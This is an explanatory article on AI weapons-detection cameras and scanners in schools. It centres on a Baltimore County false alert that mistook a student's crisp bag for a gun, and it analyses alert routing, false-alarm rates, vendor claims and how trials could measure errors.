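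According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organization, investigators from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded in a November 2025 report that the software had reacted to the student's hand movement, including its position and angle, and not just to the bag. He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other image problems had made it look like a gun. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture.

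The detector therefore made the first error. Omnilert's staff made the second, since the company told CBS News that it had verified the image before forwarding it. The district's reviewers then reached the right answer within two minutes, but their decision did not stop the response. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the text message, followed its link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing it only after contacting the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

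Each person who receives a false alert might overlook its cancellation and call the police. Suppose a district has 12 false alerts a day and sends each to 15 people, creating 180 chances a day for this to happen. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would happen about every 18 months. Halving the false alerts through site adaptation would halve the risk. Sending each alert to three people instead of 15 would cut the risk to a fifth, without changing the detector or the number of guns it misses.

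A district could also hold every alert until its reviewers have decided, which would have stopped the alert at Kenwood from reaching the principal. But in a real shooting, a two-minute review would delay the warning, and the firing at Antioch lasted only 17 seconds. A possible compromise is to warn everyone at once but let only the reviewers call the police. Baltimore County describes a similar procedure, in which other administrators receive alerts and cancellations for awareness only, but it failed at Kenwood because nothing enforced it.

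The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. School officials said administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but investigators couldn't verify this because nobody supplied attendance records. After the incident, the district announced "Omnilert retraining", which meant retraining people rather than the neural network.

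The Inspector General also found no bias in the alert. According to The Banner's summary, the software follows moving objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen, who is Black, was with three other Black students, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part, including in the decision to call the police. A detector with no information about race can still make more errors for some groups, for example if the contrast between a hand and an object affects its score. Testing for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

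### What the students allege

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the Board of Education, and individual school and police officials on November 17, 2026, according to *Omnilert*, a page about the case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them. They want damages and a court order stopping the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The following points are their allegations, which no court has tested.

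They say that the software gave the object a 90% probability of being a firearm, and that Omnilert's monitoring team approved an image before forwarding it. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the principal then sent the school's police officer a screenshot from the original alert without acknowledging the cancellation, and that police dispatched officers at 7:21. At least six police cars arrived. According to the complaint, as summarized in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the officers had not seen the cancellation, and they handcuffed and searched all four students.

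Raising the threshold alone would have been a poor remedy. The false alert scored 90%, so the operator would have had to set the threshold above 0.9 to suppress it, and the system would then have missed every real gun that scored lower. If the scores were calibrated, one in ten alerts at that level would still be wrong, but a single wrong alert is not enough to tell whether they were calibrated.

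A Florida school locked down after a detection system mistook a clarinet for a gun. If a reviewer approved that alert, as the companies' procedures require, both the detector and the human review failed. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers had recognized that the alert there was false.

### How many alerts Baltimore County received

The Inspector General's report also gives figures for ordinary operation. The district's system searches images from 9,500 cameras. Staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, according to The Banner. Matthews reports that, at an earlier stage, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software had first flagged. The 96% figure is less certain because The Banner's article, which confirms the 1% figure, does not mention it, and Newsweek states that it used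 an AI assistant to produce Matthews's article.

If both are right, 10,000 flagged objects lead to 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls to the police. The students' lawyers infer from the report that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but this overstates the error rate because, as Matthews points out, some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has worked as intended, even if the reviewer sees no reason to call anyone.

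Lon Engel, one of the lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). He did not say whether he was counting alerts before or after Omnilert's filtering, but the figure probably refers to alerts that reached the district. Over the two years that the Inspector General examined, 12 a day comes to about 8,800, which fits the "thousands" of alerts that reached staff. If 12 a day were the number before filtering, staff would have received only about 350.

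Twelve false alerts a day across 9,500 cameras is one per camera about every 26 months. Before the company's filtering, the same estimate gives 300 a day, or roughly one per camera each month. These numbers are rough because they rest on a figure from one side of a lawsuit and don't account for cameras being connected gradually in the first months.

Matthews reports that the county allocated $560,000 a year, or about $59 per camera, for Omnilert's monitoring service to do this filtering. Better adaptation to each site could reduce the filtering needed, but a fixed fee would not necessarily fall as a result.

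None of these figures gives a miss rate, because records of reviewed alerts contain no missed guns.

### The companies' case for human review

Omnilert defends sending doubtful images to human reviewers, telling WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This argument is sound if the reviewers are quick and everyone else has to follow their decisions. The school's safety staff cancelled the Kenwood alert within about two minutes, which Omnilert cites as proof that review works. The review did work, but the order to stand down depended on a text message.

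Reviewers at VOLT AI, an Omnilert competitor, replay the seconds around each detection. VOLT AI's chief executive, Dmitry Sokolowski, says in WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026) that this lets the company "make sure that no false positives are actually sent out". He also says that his system would never make the Kenwood mistake because a person verifies each incident, but Omnilert's staff had verified the Kenwood alert too.

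Replaying the surrounding seconds could still be an advantage, since Omnilert's team approved an image, according to the students' complaint. A bag that looks like a gun in one frame may be recognizable as a bag when its owner reaches into it. However, the Kenwood principal watched the video and still reported the alert. To support a claim of no false positives, Sokolowski would need to give a count of alerts sent and checked over a stated number of cameras and days, which he does not do in that interview.

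ZeroEyes, a third supplier, told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, real and fake. This is evidence that such systems can find visible guns outside a laboratory. But the count doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the detections that human reviewers rejected, or a miss rate, because nobody knows how many guns passed the cameras undetected. Counts of customer alerts or arrests have the same two gaps, and arrests also depend on how fast police arrive.

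Early warning remains the strongest argument for these systems. Someone who walks across a car park with a rifle may be visible for a minute before firing, and few schools have a guard watching every screen. However, the magazine Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented shootings in real settings such as schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that researchers do not yet know how valid they are in the real world.

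### Whether the change of site caused the errors

The published facts are not enough to establish that domain shift caused the false alarms over the bag of crisps and the clarinet. Both objects fit the description of a hard negative and might also have fooled the detector on the vendor's own test footage. To show domain shift, someone would have to run the same version of the detector on footage from the training sites and from Kenwood, and find a higher false-alarm rate at Kenwood. Retraining it on Kenwood's images and repeating the test would then show whether adaptation helped.

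The Antioch case provides even less evidence. If no camera running detection filmed the gun, the detector had no image of it to score, so its performance on that school's footage did not contribute to the failure.

Baltimore County would be a good place for such a test, because its reviewers have already judged thousands of alerts, and the rejected ones could serve as hard negatives for training. After Kenwood, the district and the Inspector General announced measures dealing with staff, messages and procedures. These changes were reasonable, because failures in those areas had let a cancelled alert reach the police, but they don't make the detector less likely to mistake a bag for a gun.

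Officials in nearby Charles County first installed detection software to spot intruders approaching from outside, and are now examining whether it works inside schools, according to the radio station WCBM. Corridors differ from school grounds in light, distances and crowds. If the officials count alerts and stage the same events in both settings, they could measure how the move indoors affects false alarms and missed detections.

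### What a trial period can show

Montgomery County, also in Maryland, planned a free 30-day trial of VOLT AI at three high schools from March 2026. A trial this long can measure false alerts. If each school had 100 cameras, the trial would cover 9,000 camera-days and produce about 11 false alerts at the rate estimated for Baltimore County.

Showing that local tuning helps is harder. Suppose the vendor adjusts the detector after the first month, and false alerts fall from 11 to 5 in the second. With only 16 alerts in total, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if the adjustment had done nothing. The number of detections before the vendor's reviewers remove most of them would be about 25 times as high, so a fall by half would be unmistakable. Buyers who want to know whether tuning works should therefore ask for the number of detections before human review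 as well as the number of alerts. Checking for missed detections would still require staged events.

Data rules can make on-site adaptation harder. Sokolowski told WTOP News that VOLT AI keeps each customer's data separate and deletes what it collects every few days. These practices protect students, but deletion also removes the footage needed to train on a site's false alarms or test a new version on them. A school could resolve this by keeping only selected clips, under stricter access rules, and recording staged events with volunteers.

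Buyers have also been slow to disclose what they agreed to test. Montgomery County's superintendent signed the contract on November 4, 2025, but the school district released it only on July 23, 2026, after a records request, according to FOX 5's *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract* (which calls the company "Vault AI"). The district had first said no such document existed, and later apologized for the error. The superintendent said the district would disclose its findings once its evaluations were complete.

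The Maryland Center for School Safety is spending two years on a wider study of how schools detect weapons and report them to police, but the study will not fill this gap. Its *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) states that every published report will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects. Districts have good reason to keep camera positions secret, since an attacker could use them, but they could still publish their camera-days, detections, alerts and staged-test results without revealing those positions.

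### Entrance scanners, where every entry counts

Baltimore's city schools use walk-through scanners made by Evolv at 27 high schools. Although these are not camera detectors, their operating data include entries that trigger no alert as well as those that do. School leaders told a city committee that the scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% trigger an alert, as CBS News reports in *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers.

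The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing. The false-alarm rate per entry is therefore close to 30%. No such rate can be calculated from a camera vendor's count of guns. Each false alarm from a scanner probably does less harm than one from a camera, because a staff member at the door can check the bag before anyone calls the police. At Kenwood, the people who received the alert were looking at a phone or a screen rather than at the student.

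The number of weapons the scanners missed is unknown even here. A school official suggested that they find so few because they deter people from bringing weapons, but they would also find few if they overlooked weapons. In Utica, New York, a student carried a hunting knife in a backpack past Evolv scanners in 2022 and later attacked a classmate, according to police. The Federal Trade Commission cited that case when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. In a 2024 settlement, the company accepted a ban on unsupported claims about its products and had to let schools cancel their contracts.

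The Aberdeen breast-screening study could count the cancers its software missed because human readers had already examined the same women. Baltimore's schools have no second check on the roughly 9,800 students a day who set off no alert. Searching a random sample of their bags would find little if weapons are rare. The schools could measure misses directly by sending staff through with test weapons hidden among laptops and water bottles. Repeating the test at each setting would show how many more weapons the system misses when it alerts less often.
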